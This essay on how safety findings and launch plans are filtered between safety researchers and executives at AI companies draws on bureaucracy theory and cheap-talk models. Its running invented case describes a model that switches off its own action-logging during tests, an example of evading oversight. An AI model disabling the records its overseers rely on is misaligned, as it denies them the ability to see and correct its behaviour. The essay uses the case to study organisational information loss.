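# How information moves between safety staff and decision-makers in AI companies

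## Who knows, who decides, and what being cut off would mean

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI models. Each employs people who study what a model might do wrong, but a much smaller group at the top decides whether to train, release or shelve it. When these leaders make decisions about risk, they therefore rely on knowledge that is often held by staff several levels below them, who may not know which decision is coming.

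Accounts of the relationship between safety staff and decision-makers differ widely. In October, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described a small set of elite researchers at OpenAI and its rivals who challenge their executives and shape company policy. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported nearly the opposite. Several employees of leading AI companies told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. The two reports may both be right, because a chief executive can give way to prominent researchers on a state bill and still not know what a tester recently found.

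### The people and the decisions

Decision-makers are the chief executive, senior executives and board directors who can approve, delay or stop a training run, a release or a deal. Safety staff study, test for or reduce the risks of the company's models. Some try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, some look for signs that it deceives its testers, and others build monitors that catch bad behaviour in use. Strategy staff prepare decisions about products, release dates, money, partnerships and government policy. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, a head of safety who can stop a release, rather than only advise on it, is also a decision-maker.

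A strategic decision is a choice about what to build, when to release it, how to divide resources or what position to take towards rivals and governments. One example is whether to start a training run, the long and costly computation that produces a model. Mills found people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to train new models at all, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Whether to release a model is also a strategic decision. Anthropic stated in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

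Computing power is scarce, so companies have to decide how to divide it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In ten of the interviews, it came up that processors serving customers cannot speed up the company's own research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Safety tests compete with both uses for processors. Curi reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California. Curi also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group.

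Companies can deliberately put some distance between the people who know and the people who decide. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a set of proposals for governing models that companies use internally, recommends that a staff team report on such use and a separate, independent board use the report to make the final decision. This distances the board from the project and its deadlines, but also makes it dependent on one document. Companies face a similar question at lower levels about whether safety staff should work apart from other researchers or among them. In 2024, several safety experts told The Information that OpenAI might have made a mistake by separating its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people, from the rest of its research.

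### A test result on its way up

An invented case shows where things can go wrong. A researcher gives a new model 400 programming tasks on a sealed test computer. In 12 of them, or 3%, the model switches off the program that records its actions and then finishes the task. She runs 40 more tasks with a longer time limit, and the model does the same in 6, or 15%. She does not know why. In her note, she gives both figures, warns that the second batch is small, and asks for a month to find the cause before anyone outside the company uses the model.

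| Who passes it on | What the next person receives | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, to team lead | 3% of ordinary tasks, 15% of longer ones; cause unknown; one month needed | Nothing |
| Team lead, to head of safety | "Switches off logging in 3% of tasks, under study", as one line among fourteen | The longer tasks and the request for a month |
| Head of safety, to chief executive | "Rare tampering with logs; monitoring in place" | The figures and the unknown cause |
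| Chief executive, to board | "Safety tests complete, nothing that blocks release" | The behaviour itself |

Nobody in this chain has lied. The team lead has a defensible reason to drop the 15%, because with 40 tasks the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 29%. But the summary then omits that even the bottom of that range is well above 3%. The head of safety believes the monitors will catch the behaviour, and the chief executive does not want to spend the board's hour on a matter his head of safety regards as under control.

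The result might also never have reached the chief executive. The researcher might have decided that 40 tasks prove little and waited for more, the team lead might have held the note back until a colleague had repeated the test, or the head of safety might have treated the problem as hers to settle. Findings can also come to seem more serious as they are passed along. If the team lead had kept the 15% figure but cut the warning about the small batch, the chief executive would have been more alarmed than the evidence justified.

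The upward flow consists of the findings, warnings and objections that pass from staff to decision-makers. Filtering is the loss or alteration of that information as it passes through people, whether they intend it or not. Some filtering is unavoidable, since no chief executive can read every test log, but it does harm when the missing information would have changed the decision. Small losses add up. If each of the four hand-offs has a 90% chance of preserving a crucial caveat, the caveat has about a 66% chance of reaching the board. If each has an 80% chance, that falls to 41%. This assumes the hand-offs are independent. In a real company, everyone shortens their summaries when a deadline is near, so the losses would cluster in the weeks before a launch, when they matter most.

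### A release date on its way down

In January, two months before the researcher ran her test, the company's chief executive and board set a launch date of 12 May because they wanted the model on sale before a funding round closed in June. The strategy staff know the date and the reason, while the head of safety knows only the date. The team lead has heard that testing must finish by 20 April, and the researcher has heard only that the standard tests take priority this spring. When she asks for a month at the end of March, she doesn't know she is asking the company to move a launch, so she writes a calm note when she might have written an urgent one or walked into the chief executive's office.

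The downward flow is the plans, reasons and pending decisions that decision-makers disclose to staff. Shielding means keeping a plan or pending decision from staff it concerns. Leaders can have ordinary motives for shielding, since planned dates can slip and information can spread between companies. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck mentions that he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

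Buck also guesses that a technical employee knows enough to close more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive, even though companies restrict some information to people with an approved need for it. He describes the estimate as uncertain. It covers everything from training methods to corporate attitudes, so an employee could know a great deal about how a model works without knowing anything about the contract that decides its launch date.

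The two flows affect each other. Staff who do not know what leaders are about to decide cannot tell which of their findings are urgent. Sociologists have also described how distrust can lock the two flows into a self-reinforcing cycle.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Safety staff are cut off" can mean that their findings do not reach decision-makers, that the findings arrive altered, that leaders do not tell staff the plans, or that staff know the plans but have no say in them. Variations on the invented case show that any one of these can happen without the others.

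Suppose everyone in the company knows about 12 May, and the chief executive meets the safety staff every week and takes their objections seriously. The team lead still holds the note back for a repeat test, and the company releases the model in the meantime. The only failure is that the finding does not arrive.

In another possible case, the company is just as open, but the summary that reaches the chief executive includes the 3% figure and omits the 15%. The researcher is allowed to speak at the release meeting, but she doesn't repeat the 15% figure because she assumes he has read it, so he bases his decision on the wrong number.

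A leader can also read everything the safety staff send without telling them his plans. Suppose their note reaches the chief executive word for word, and he asks them what conditions any release must meet and adopts their answer. He does not mention the release date or that the first customer runs an electricity grid, and the staff learn of the plan from the newspapers. They influenced the conditions but could not object to a customer they had never heard of. Hiding a plan from staff therefore tends to deprive them of influence over it.

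In yet another company, the note arrives complete and staff hear an explanation of the date and the funding round at a meeting in March, but the board has already voted. The staff there lack voice, which is a chance to state an objection or proposal to someone who can act on it before the decision is made, so questions after the vote do not count. Voice is not a veto, and a researcher who argues for a delay and loses has still had it.

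People disagree about how much say technical staff have in practice. An essay from Brookings, a US research institute, argues that they may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and that executives at the AI companies agree in private. Curi attributes this power to the scarcity of the most sought-after researchers, whose pay packages run into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and employees told her that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the shift to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies attributed it to executives adapting to a political backlash. Even if the researchers are right about their influence, it depends on the threat that a rival will hire them, so a junior tester whom the company could replace in a month may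 have very little.

### Knowing the risk and accepting it

In another version of this case, the full note reaches the chief executive. He reads the 15% figure, tells the researcher the launch date, and spends an hour with her before he decides. He still launches on 12 May, because he expects a rival to release a similar model in April with weaker safeguards and thinks a month's delay would protect nobody. All four claims are false in this version, but the model is on sale with a fault that no one understands.

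Some evidence suggests that real executives weigh things this way. Many of them agree that the technology poses risks, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but they also have to consider planned stock listings, fears that an agreement among rivals to pause would raise antitrust concerns, and Chinese companies with competitive models. Two people who attended a staff meeting in September 2026 said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and concedes that new models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same document to mean that Anthropic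 will not slow the pace of development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

However, a prospectus is weak evidence of what a particular leader knows. Companies that plan to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and a general warning to investors does not show that anyone at the top has seen a given test. Anthropic's conduct is also mixed. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited the delayed pretraining. A leader can also sincerely believe that he has weighed a risk when filtering has changed the information that reached him. For example, a chief executive who accepts a reported 3% rate of log tampering has not accepted the risk if the true rate is 15%.

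This possibility calls for a different remedy. Fuller reports, or a direct line from the researcher to the board, would help when findings don't reach decision-makers, but not when a leader has the facts and fears a competitor. In that case, a law or agreement that also binds the competitor might help. To an employee several levels down, the two situations look the same, because in both someone raises a warning and the company releases the model anyway.

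### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

Sociological theories and economic models explain why people withhold or soften what they know, but they cannot establish that anyone did so at a given company. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually with volunteers who have little to lose. Accident inquiries in other industries have used internal memos, but only after the damage was done. Company documents set out who should be told what, and some omit even that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company whose published safety policy mentions no procedure for escalating incidents and leaves certain release decisions to an "appropriate governance function". Sworn testimony is better evidence, but few events reach a court.

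Interviews and press reports come closest to showing daily practice, but they depend on who agrees to talk. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed. Of the 25 who accepted, seven worked at a leading AI company and four had left one. The interviews were about automating AI research, so even those eleven people can tell us little about whether a warning reached a board. The employees who told Mills that executives were out of touch could describe how their leaders seemed to them, but they may not have known what those leaders had read.

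Most of the messages and drafts between staff and executives that could settle such questions are private. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI disputes this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Most of the correspondence that would test these accounts belongs to OpenAI.

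## Sociological theories of filtering and distrust

Most theories of how hierarchies lose information come from books that economists and sociologists published between the 1960s and the 1980s. These writers studied government departments, armies, factories and large manufacturers to learn why leaders so often misunderstood what was happening below them.

### Officials who pass up what serves them

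The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that an official's career shapes what he reports. An official depends on his superiors, unlike people in a market, who can trade with someone else. As Coyne summarises the argument in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, government has no profit by which to measure an official's work, so his surest route to promotion is to please his superiors. According to Mises Wire, Tullock objected that officials may not want to pass on the most accurate summary when a more welcome one would do more for their careers. He therefore doubted the hopeful view that each layer of an intelligence service keeps the best of what it receives, until the president reads a two-page memo drawn from the work of hundreds of thousands of agents.

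Tullock thought that messages would degrade even among honest people. He compared a bureaucracy to the game in which players whisper a sentence down a line. In a passage that Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes, he argued that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the line and the complexity of the message. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* gives the example of a Massachusetts snowstorm described to students in Louisiana as a "hurricane with snow". The students understood how serious the storm was, but anyone who took the phrase literally would have learned something false about blizzards. A tester who explains a result to her manager has to simplify in the same way, and the chief executive can't easily ask her what she meant when two other people stand between them.

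Coyne applies Tullock's ideas to the American occupation of Iraq. Its civilian head, Paul Bremer, banned thousands of members of the former ruling party from government and military posts without consulting people on the ground, and Coyne attributes this partly to the size of the organisation beneath him. But Coyne also reports that senior Pentagon officials ignored memos from an office responsible for peace operations. Filtering therefore explains only part of the failure, since those memos did reach the officials.

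Anthony Downs, an economist who advised the research organisation RAND, was more specific about motives. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) distinguishes five types of official. Climbers want power, income and prestige, and conservers want to keep what they already have. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, advocates to a broader policy or organisation, and statesmen to society as a whole. Downs expected all of them to distort what they pass on. In the invented case of the model that switched off its logging program, a climber might drop the 15% figure because a delay would make his team look bad. A zealot for safety might keep the figure and drop the warning that it came from only 40 tasks.

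Downs argued that these distortions often accumulate, rather than cancel out, as the number of levels rises. Leaders may then receive an overly optimistic picture that reflects what they already believed and wanted.

Downs did not count a profit-making company as a bureau, because its customers judge what it makes. He did count company departments whose work nobody buys separately, such as Chevrolet's public relations staff. A safety team fits that description. A chief executive soon learns from customer complaints if a model writes poor code, but can't tell from sales figures whether it sometimes switches off its logs.

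### Why losing bad news is worse than losing news at random

Tullock's point about long chains can be written as a formula. If each transfer keeps a share *p* of the information, the top receives *p* to the power *n* after *n* transfers. A caveat with an 80% chance of being passed on at each of four hand-offs therefore has a 41% chance of reaching the board. If each of six transfers keeps 50% of the information, 1.6% reaches the top.

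A chief executive may need only 1.6% of what his company knows, provided his staff choose it well. The harm from losing the rest depends on what they drop. Suppose testers produce 100 findings, 90 reassuring and 10 alarming, and each finding has to pass through four transfers.

| | Everything has the same chance | Bad news has a lower chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving each transfer | 80% for all findings | 95% if reassuring, 60% if alarming |
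| Reassuring findings that arrive | 37 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| Alarming findings that arrive | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Alarming share of what arrives | 10% | Under 2% |

With uniform loss, the chief executive knows that he sees only some of the findings, but those he sees are representative. Selective loss gives him almost twice as many findings but a much more misleading impression, and he may feel better informed because so many reach him.

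Selective loss also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 10% chance that testers have found a serious fault, and he hears nothing. If staff always passed on serious faults, he could conclude that testers had found none. But if a finding has a 60% chance of surviving each transfer, it has only a 13% chance of getting through four, so hearing nothing should lower his estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

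### Hierarchy, specialisation and centralisation

A company could lose information even if none of its employees were trying to climb the ranks. In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), the sociologist Harold Wilensky treated hierarchy, specialisation and centralisation as separate causes of failures of "intelligence", by which he meant gathering and interpreting what decision-makers need to know.

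Subordinates in a hierarchy have a reason to hide information, because their superiors use it to judge their work, and they often have the opportunity. Wilensky cited machinists who invented better cutting tools and hid them, which gave the machinists more control over the pace of work. Superiors also discount information from people of low rank. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a summary of one of Wilensky's chapters, gives the example of Pearl Harbor, where subordinate officers understood the warning signs but the heads of the Army and Navy never received them. Wilensky expected the worst distortion in tall organisations that emphasise rank. He preferred organisations with few ranks and a large middle level, where there would be more specialists with something to report.

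Specialisation can hide a danger even when nobody has a motive to conceal it. In the invented company, the researcher knows that the model tampers with logs, and the sales staff know that the first customer runs an electricity grid, but neither has both of the facts needed to recognise the danger. Diane Vaughan later included this kind of division in what she called structural secrecy. Removing a layer of management would not help, because the two facts would still be in different departments.

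A central office can put the pieces of information together, but it may be far from the events it describes, and leaders may trust it too much. Critics blamed Pearl Harbor on the lack of a central intelligence organisation, and the United States then built one. Wilensky observed that within 25 years, misleading reports from intelligence agencies had helped draw two presidents into disastrous ventures in places such as Cuba and Vietnam. A head of safety who assembles every team's results for the chief executive is in a similar position. If she misjudges a result, the chief executive has no other account to compare with hers.

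Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch. Only people with clearance can challenge a secret report, and *Enemies of Intelligence* adds that people with dissenting opinions tend not to get clearance. Compartmentalisation limits a project's information to people with an approved need to see it. This can protect a model from theft, but it can also exclude a colleague who would have spotted an error.

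Wilensky doubted that any single reform could solve these problems, because organisations also need the things that cause them. People need to specialise to master difficult tasks, managers need some hierarchy to direct staff, and someone has to coordinate the whole. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence 3* (2010) accepts his warning against single-minded reform but objects that he could not have foreseen the more radical alternatives to hierarchy that came later. But a company without ranks would still have specialists who didn't know what the others knew.

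### Isolated layers and managers who avoid being told

Michel Crozier, a French sociologist, studied a clerical agency in Paris and the state tobacco factories for *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). He found that each rank formed a closed group, or stratum, that had little contact with the others. Employees accepted many impersonal rules because these protected them from the whims of their superiors. But only people at the top could change the rules, and they did not know the work well, as the employees below them did. When the rules produced bad results, leaders added more rules and moved more decisions to the top, so the people making decisions knew even less about the work.

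In the tobacco factories, rules covered almost everything except what to do when a machine broke down. Only maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them power over everyone else. They guarded their knowledge, and the written repair instructions had disappeared from the plants. Something similar could happen in an AI company that responded to each missed warning with another mandatory form. Staff would fill in the forms, but any information the forms left out would stay with the few people who understood it.

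In *Moral Mazes* (1988), Robert Jackall attributed much of the filtering to the person who ought to receive the news. He interviewed managers in large American companies and found that they left details to their subordinates and took credit for the subordinates' work. A chief executive would set a target and leave his subordinates to work out how to meet it, and they would do the same to theirs. This saved time and spared superiors guilty knowledge. A manager who knows about a fault must either fix it or answer for leaving it alone, so subordinates learned which news their manager preferred not to hear.

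Managers who moved quickly from post to post could also benefit from delay, leaving their successors to deal with the consequences. At a chemical company Jackall described, executives postponed an expensive repair to a battery of coke ovens, and the company eventually paid many times what the repair would have cost.

Many companies refused Jackall access, so his few cases cannot show how common this behaviour is, but they suggest that writing clearer reports may not help much. If the invented chief executive has signalled that he wants to hear only whether the monitors work, the head of safety can write a clear account of the log tampering and still decide not to send it.

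### The closed information loop

These accounts explain why staff and leaders might withhold information, but not why one side's silence would provoke the other's. The British industrial sociologist Alan Fox addressed that question in *Beyond Contract* (1974). He argued that organisations express trust and distrust through the jobs and rules they create, whatever the people involved feel about each other. A closely supervised worker with little discretion infers that management does not trust him, so he does only what the rules require. Management takes this as proof that he needs watching and tightens the rules again. Fox called this a low-trust dynamic. He also described the reverse, in which wider discretion encourages commitment and makes further discretion seem safe.

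Chris Argyris, an American organisational theorist, explained why people inside such a cycle rarely talk about it. He used the term "defensive routines" for habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat and so prevent them from learning what caused it. A manager might tell his staff to speak freely but be careful what they raise. He acts as though the message were consistent, and nobody mentions the contradiction or that they are avoiding it. In research published in 1966, Argyris found that participants in more than 265 executive meetings spent almost no time examining how their groups worked, even when personal tensions had halted discussion.

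Together, the two theories describe a closed information loop. In the invented company, it might develop like this:

1. A newspaper publishes the launch date of an earlier model. The chief executive cannot find out who leaked it, so he tells fewer people about the next launch.
2. The researcher discovers that colleagues know the new date and she does not. She concludes that leaders distrust her team. She also can't tell which of her findings bear on the launch.
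3. She starts to report more cautiously. She waits until she is certain and words her notes so that nobody can blame her later.
4. The chief executive receives a late, heavily qualified warning a week before launch. He decides that the safety staff are either indecisive or trying to obstruct him, and he tells them less about the launch after that.
5. He calls his silence security and she calls hers rigour. Neither asks whether the secrecy caused the late warning.

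The loop could also begin with staff. If the company launches a model over their objections, they may stop raising objections early, and leaders may then leave them out of planning because they seem to have little to contribute. According to Fox, the loop can start without an incident, because a new access rule can convey distrust on its own.

The cycle of filtering and distrust sustains itself because each side sees how the other behaves but not its own part in causing that behavior. The chief executive never finds out what the researcher would have reported if she had known the date. Both may be acting sensibly given what they can see, so neither has an obvious reason to change.

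Some of these cycles die out. Suppose leaders withhold ten plans, staff respond by holding back five warnings, and leaders then withhold two or three more plans. If each reaction is half the size of the one before, the total number of withheld plans settles at about 13. But if staff hold back one warning for every withheld plan, and leaders withhold one more plan for every missing warning, the cycle continues until the two sides share nothing. A damaging cycle therefore requires strong reactions on both sides as well as an initial quarrel.

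Distrust may also be justified, as when someone on the safety staff really is passing plans to a newspaper. The order of events helps to distinguish this case from a loop in which a leader's distrust creates the problem he suspects. The loop is more plausible if reports grew late and guarded only after leaders began to share less.

To break the loop, one side has to act before it has grounds for trust. The chief executive could disclose a pending decision early, starting with one the company could survive if it became public, and then either act on the staff's objections or explain why he won't. The researcher could send rough findings sooner and label them as rough. Fox's argument implies that a friendly meeting will achieve little if the access rules still convey suspicion. Argyris tried to use training to get people to discuss the subjects they avoided, and reported that one top management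 group behaved differently for nearly a year afterwards. An independent evaluator found similar but inconclusive results. Crozier was more pessimistic and thought rigid bureaucracies changed mostly through crises.

Fox was thinking mainly of workers in routine jobs. Safety researchers choose many of their own experiments and earn far more, so by his criteria their employers trust them considerably in their daily work. The loop is therefore more likely to form around launch dates, contracts and government policy, where researchers may have no discretion. Later researchers have measured how trust affects what subordinates report, which Fox did not do.

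### Can only equals communicate?

The best-known popular version of these ideas is the SNAFU principle, from the satirical novel *Illuminatus!* (1975) by Robert Anton Wilson and Robert Shea. It holds that communication is possible only between equals. The name comes from military slang for a situation that is normally a mess. Wilson reasoned that people tell a man with a gun only what they think will not make him shoot, so he has to make decisions for people who are afraid to tell him what they see.

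Taken literally, the principle is false. Researchers who study dangerous work often retell the story of a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. His superiors diverted the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony. A carrier has about as strict a hierarchy as any organisation, but the seaman could expect his superiors not to punish him for an honest report. Wilson also gave a weaker version of the principle, that accurate communication needs a situation without punishment, and the carrier story supports it.

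An AI company might find the carrier's practice harder to copy. The crew could search the deck and have an answer within hours, but the hypothetical researcher needs a month to explain her result, and may then find that the model was safe to launch all along. Leaders who want to hear about such results have to reward people whose warnings sometimes prove wrong, even though those warnings cause much more disruption than a diverted flight.

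A long management chain does not always stop bad news, either. Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy* describes the espionage scandal over Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The top of the responsible department had grown from 10 layers to 18 by 1998, yet about half of Washington had heard about the laboratory's weaknesses. The warning got through, but with so many managers, nobody would take responsibility for the weaknesses.

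Raymond Arnold's essay *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* deals more directly with organisations that work on AI. Arnold argues that in a company with only a chief executive and a worker who makes widgets, both are in contact with reality, because one sees the profits and the other sees the widgets. With three layers of managers between them, the people in the middle layer never talk to anyone who handles a concrete problem. Their superiors judge them by rough signs of progress, so they learn to produce those signs. Managers who do this well get promoted and hire people like themselves, until much of the company is pretending and few people notice. Arnold calls this process recursive because each generation of managers builds on the distortions of the one before.

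Arnold thinks organisations that try to make AI safe are especially vulnerable because they get so little feedback. It is easy to tell whether a widget works, but researchers may disagree for years about whether a safety method has helped. Downs's point about work that no customer judges raises the same worry. The evidence in the essay is a few anecdotes, however. Arnold calls the arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy" and suggests that someone should measure how common and how strong the effect is. One of the anecdotes also counts against any simple link between rank and distortion. Arnold and a colleague in another Spotify office, neither of whom managed the other, discovered that they were building overlapping tools. Each found reasons to keep his own, and both carried on for about another year.

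### What leaders can do, and what it costs

Tullock proposed letting people lower in the hierarchy make more of the decisions, so that information passes through fewer layers. If the head of safety can stop a release herself, the decision does not depend on her reasons reaching the chief executive intact. But she may give too little weight to things he knows about, such as the funding round. Tullock also proposed random checks on subordinates' work. The chief executive could read two of the year's original test notes, chosen at random. Because nobody would know in advance which two, every manager would have a reason to summarise honestly.

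Downs expanded his theory into a book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), which gives leaders several other ways to correct what they hear. One is to discount a known bias. If the chief executive knows that alarming findings have a 60% chance of surviving each of four transfers, he can take a single alarming report as a sign that there are seven or eight such findings lower down. But if the true chance is 80%, the same report implies only two or three. Staff may also notice the adjustment and change how they report. If he routinely assumes that safety staff exaggerate, he will underestimate a risk that a researcher reports accurately, which gives her a reason to exaggerate next time. This can start a closed information loop even in a company where everyone was honest at first.

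Leaders can also use overlapping sources or bypass layers of management. Downs wrote that leaders need these methods, though they look wasteful, to tell how much the official channel distorts information. If each transfer again has a 60% chance of passing a warning on, it has a 13% chance of getting through four transfers. With a second, independent chain of the same length, the chance that at least one copy arrives is 24%. A single copy has a 36% chance if the researcher can skip two of the transfers, and a 60% chance if she can write directly to the chief executive. A shorter route therefore improves the chance that bad news arrives more than a duplicate route does, and the duplicate helps even less if both teams report to the same head of safety.

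Bypass channels depend on people who will use them and leaders who have time to respond. Arnold tells of a company of about 500 people where a woman's new manager distorted his team's figures and sometimes lied about them. She met regularly with his boss, a former manager of hers whom she respected. As Arnold remembers it, she waited months to raise the problem because she feared a long conflict, and when she did, the boss was too busy to act. A company could create an independent office to deal with such complaints, but that office would have its own managers and summaries. Downs warned that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to produce another.

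Some filtering has to remain. In a company of 1,000 people, a chief executive who spent five minutes a week on a note from each of them would need 83 hours a week. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) cites Downs for the general rule that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. Without managers who summarise, a leader would hear from a handful of people and know nothing about the rest. *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* argues that a larger organisation gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so there must be a best size, though it does not say what that size is.

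A reader with more than ten years' experience in middle management made a related defence in reply to Arnold. Suppose the people who make a widget want it blue because blue is easier, the marketing staff want it red because red sells, and the logistics staff want it smaller. No team can settle the question alone, and it is too minor for the chief executive, so managers have to weigh the three requests and will probably disappoint two of the teams. The researcher whose note becomes one line among fourteen may be unable to tell a sensible judgement of this kind from a harmful omission without knowing what the other thirteen lines said.

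## Economic models of advice and authority

Tullock and Downs blamed lost information mainly on officials' ambitions. Economists later built models in which a small difference in aims is enough to cause the loss. Everyone in these models is rational and understands what the others want, and nobody has to say anything false, but the decision-maker still learns less than their advisers could have told them.

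The models show which conditions are enough to cause this loss, and the remedy often depends on those conditions.

### Why an honest adviser stays vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker does not. She can tell him but cannot prove it. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the adviser gives up nothing by sending them and the decision-maker cannot check them.

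In the simplest version, the adviser observes the state, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants to choose an action equal to the state, while the adviser wants an action that is higher by *b*, which both of them know. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

Suppose the action is the delay before a model's release, with 1 standing for ten weeks. The state is the delay the chief executive would choose if he knew everything the safety researcher knows about a fault. The gap *b* is the difference between their tolerances for risk. If *b* is 0.1, she always wants to wait one week longer than he would with the same information.

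She cannot credibly give him an exact number of weeks. If he believed her, she would add a week to the right number. He would expect this and subtract a week, so she would add two, and so on.

Two vague words work better. Suppose she says "short" when the state is below some cut *c* and "long" when it is above. He responds to each word with the average of the states it could mean, which is *c*/2 for "short" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "long". When the state is exactly at the cut, she must be indifferent between these two actions, so her ideal has to lie halfway between them:

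*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, and therefore *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3, or three weeks. The chief executive waits one and a half weeks after "short" and six and a half after "long". Suppose he would want to wait two and a half weeks if he knew the facts, so she wants three and a half. "Short" gives her two weeks too few. She would like to exaggerate a little, but she can only do so by saying "long", which gives her three weeks too many, so she truthfully says "short".

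When the state lies in a range of width *w* and he picks the middle, his average squared error is *w*²/12. The state falls in the lower range 30% of the time and the upper range 70% of the time, so his expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. With no advice it would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Her vague advice reduces his expected loss by nearly two-thirds.

"Short" is more informative than "long", however, because it narrows the answer to a range of three weeks rather than seven. A chief executive whose adviser is more cautious than he is therefore learns more from her reassurances than from her warnings. When she says "long", he can't tell whether the fault deserves four weeks or ten.

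As the gap grows, the cut moves down, to 0.1 when *b* is 0.2 and to 0 when *b* is 0.25. At that point she would say "long" whatever she had found, so he would learn nothing from her. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that advice of this kind always takes the form of ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such an outcome exists, but the theorem still holds.

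Advice can also fail when the gap is small. If the chief executive ignores everything the researcher says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words mean nothing, he is right to ignore them. Two people with a gap of 0.1 could get stuck this way, although both would do better with "short" and "long". He might also overestimate the gap. If he thinks it is 0.25 when it is zero, he will disregard someone who agrees with him completely, so distrust of the kind Fox described will do the same damage as a real disagreement.

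Advice can become less informative when the adviser is more competent or the decision-maker knows more. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a model meant mainly for political leaders and their officials, identifies a wide range of circumstances in which more competent advisers give less informative advice. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an adviser's messages can become less informative when the decision-maker has some information of his own. A chief executive who reads the test logs himself might therefore get vaguer summaries from the people who wrote those logs.

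### Letting the adviser decide

The chief executive could instead let the researcher set the delay. She would always choose one week more than he would want. His loss would be *b*², or 0.01, which is about a third of his loss when he asks for her advice and then decides himself.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared these two arrangements and found that decision-makers do better by handing over the decision unless the conflict of aims is too large relative to their own uncertainty. The table shows the comparison for the example above, where deciding without any advice gives a loss of 0.083.

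| Gap *b* | The most she can convey | His loss if he asks, then decides | His loss if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | Which of two ranges | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | Which of two ranges | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Handing over the decision remains better until the gap reaches about 0.29. When the gap is 0.25, she can tell him nothing useful, but he still gains by letting her decide, because she will act on what she knows. This depends on how little he knows. If he were already sure that the right delay lay between four and six weeks, his loss from deciding alone would be only about 0.003, and he should keep the decision even with a gap as small as 0.1.

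Dessein also found that a decision-maker sometimes does better by giving the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the gap is 0.3, so that the researcher's advice is worthless to the chief executive and letting her decide would give him a loss of 0.090. A head of safety whose tolerance for risk lies halfway between theirs could question the researcher and then decide. The researcher would be more candid with the head of safety, because they disagree less, and the chief executive's loss would fall to about 0.066. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

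These results rely on the strong assumptions that the adviser already has all the relevant information and wants the same small amount of extra caution whatever she finds. The researcher in the invented company didn't know about the June funding round, so her choice of delay could have done far more harm than the model allows for. She might also want one week more delay than the chief executive for a minor fault, but a year more for a serious one.

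The model counts only the chief executive's losses. If the public's tolerance for risk is closer to the researcher's, an arrangement that gives him a loss of 0.01 might give the public no loss at all. The model can be used to work out how he can get what he wants, but not to judge whether he wants the right thing.

### Why people who expect to be overruled investigate less

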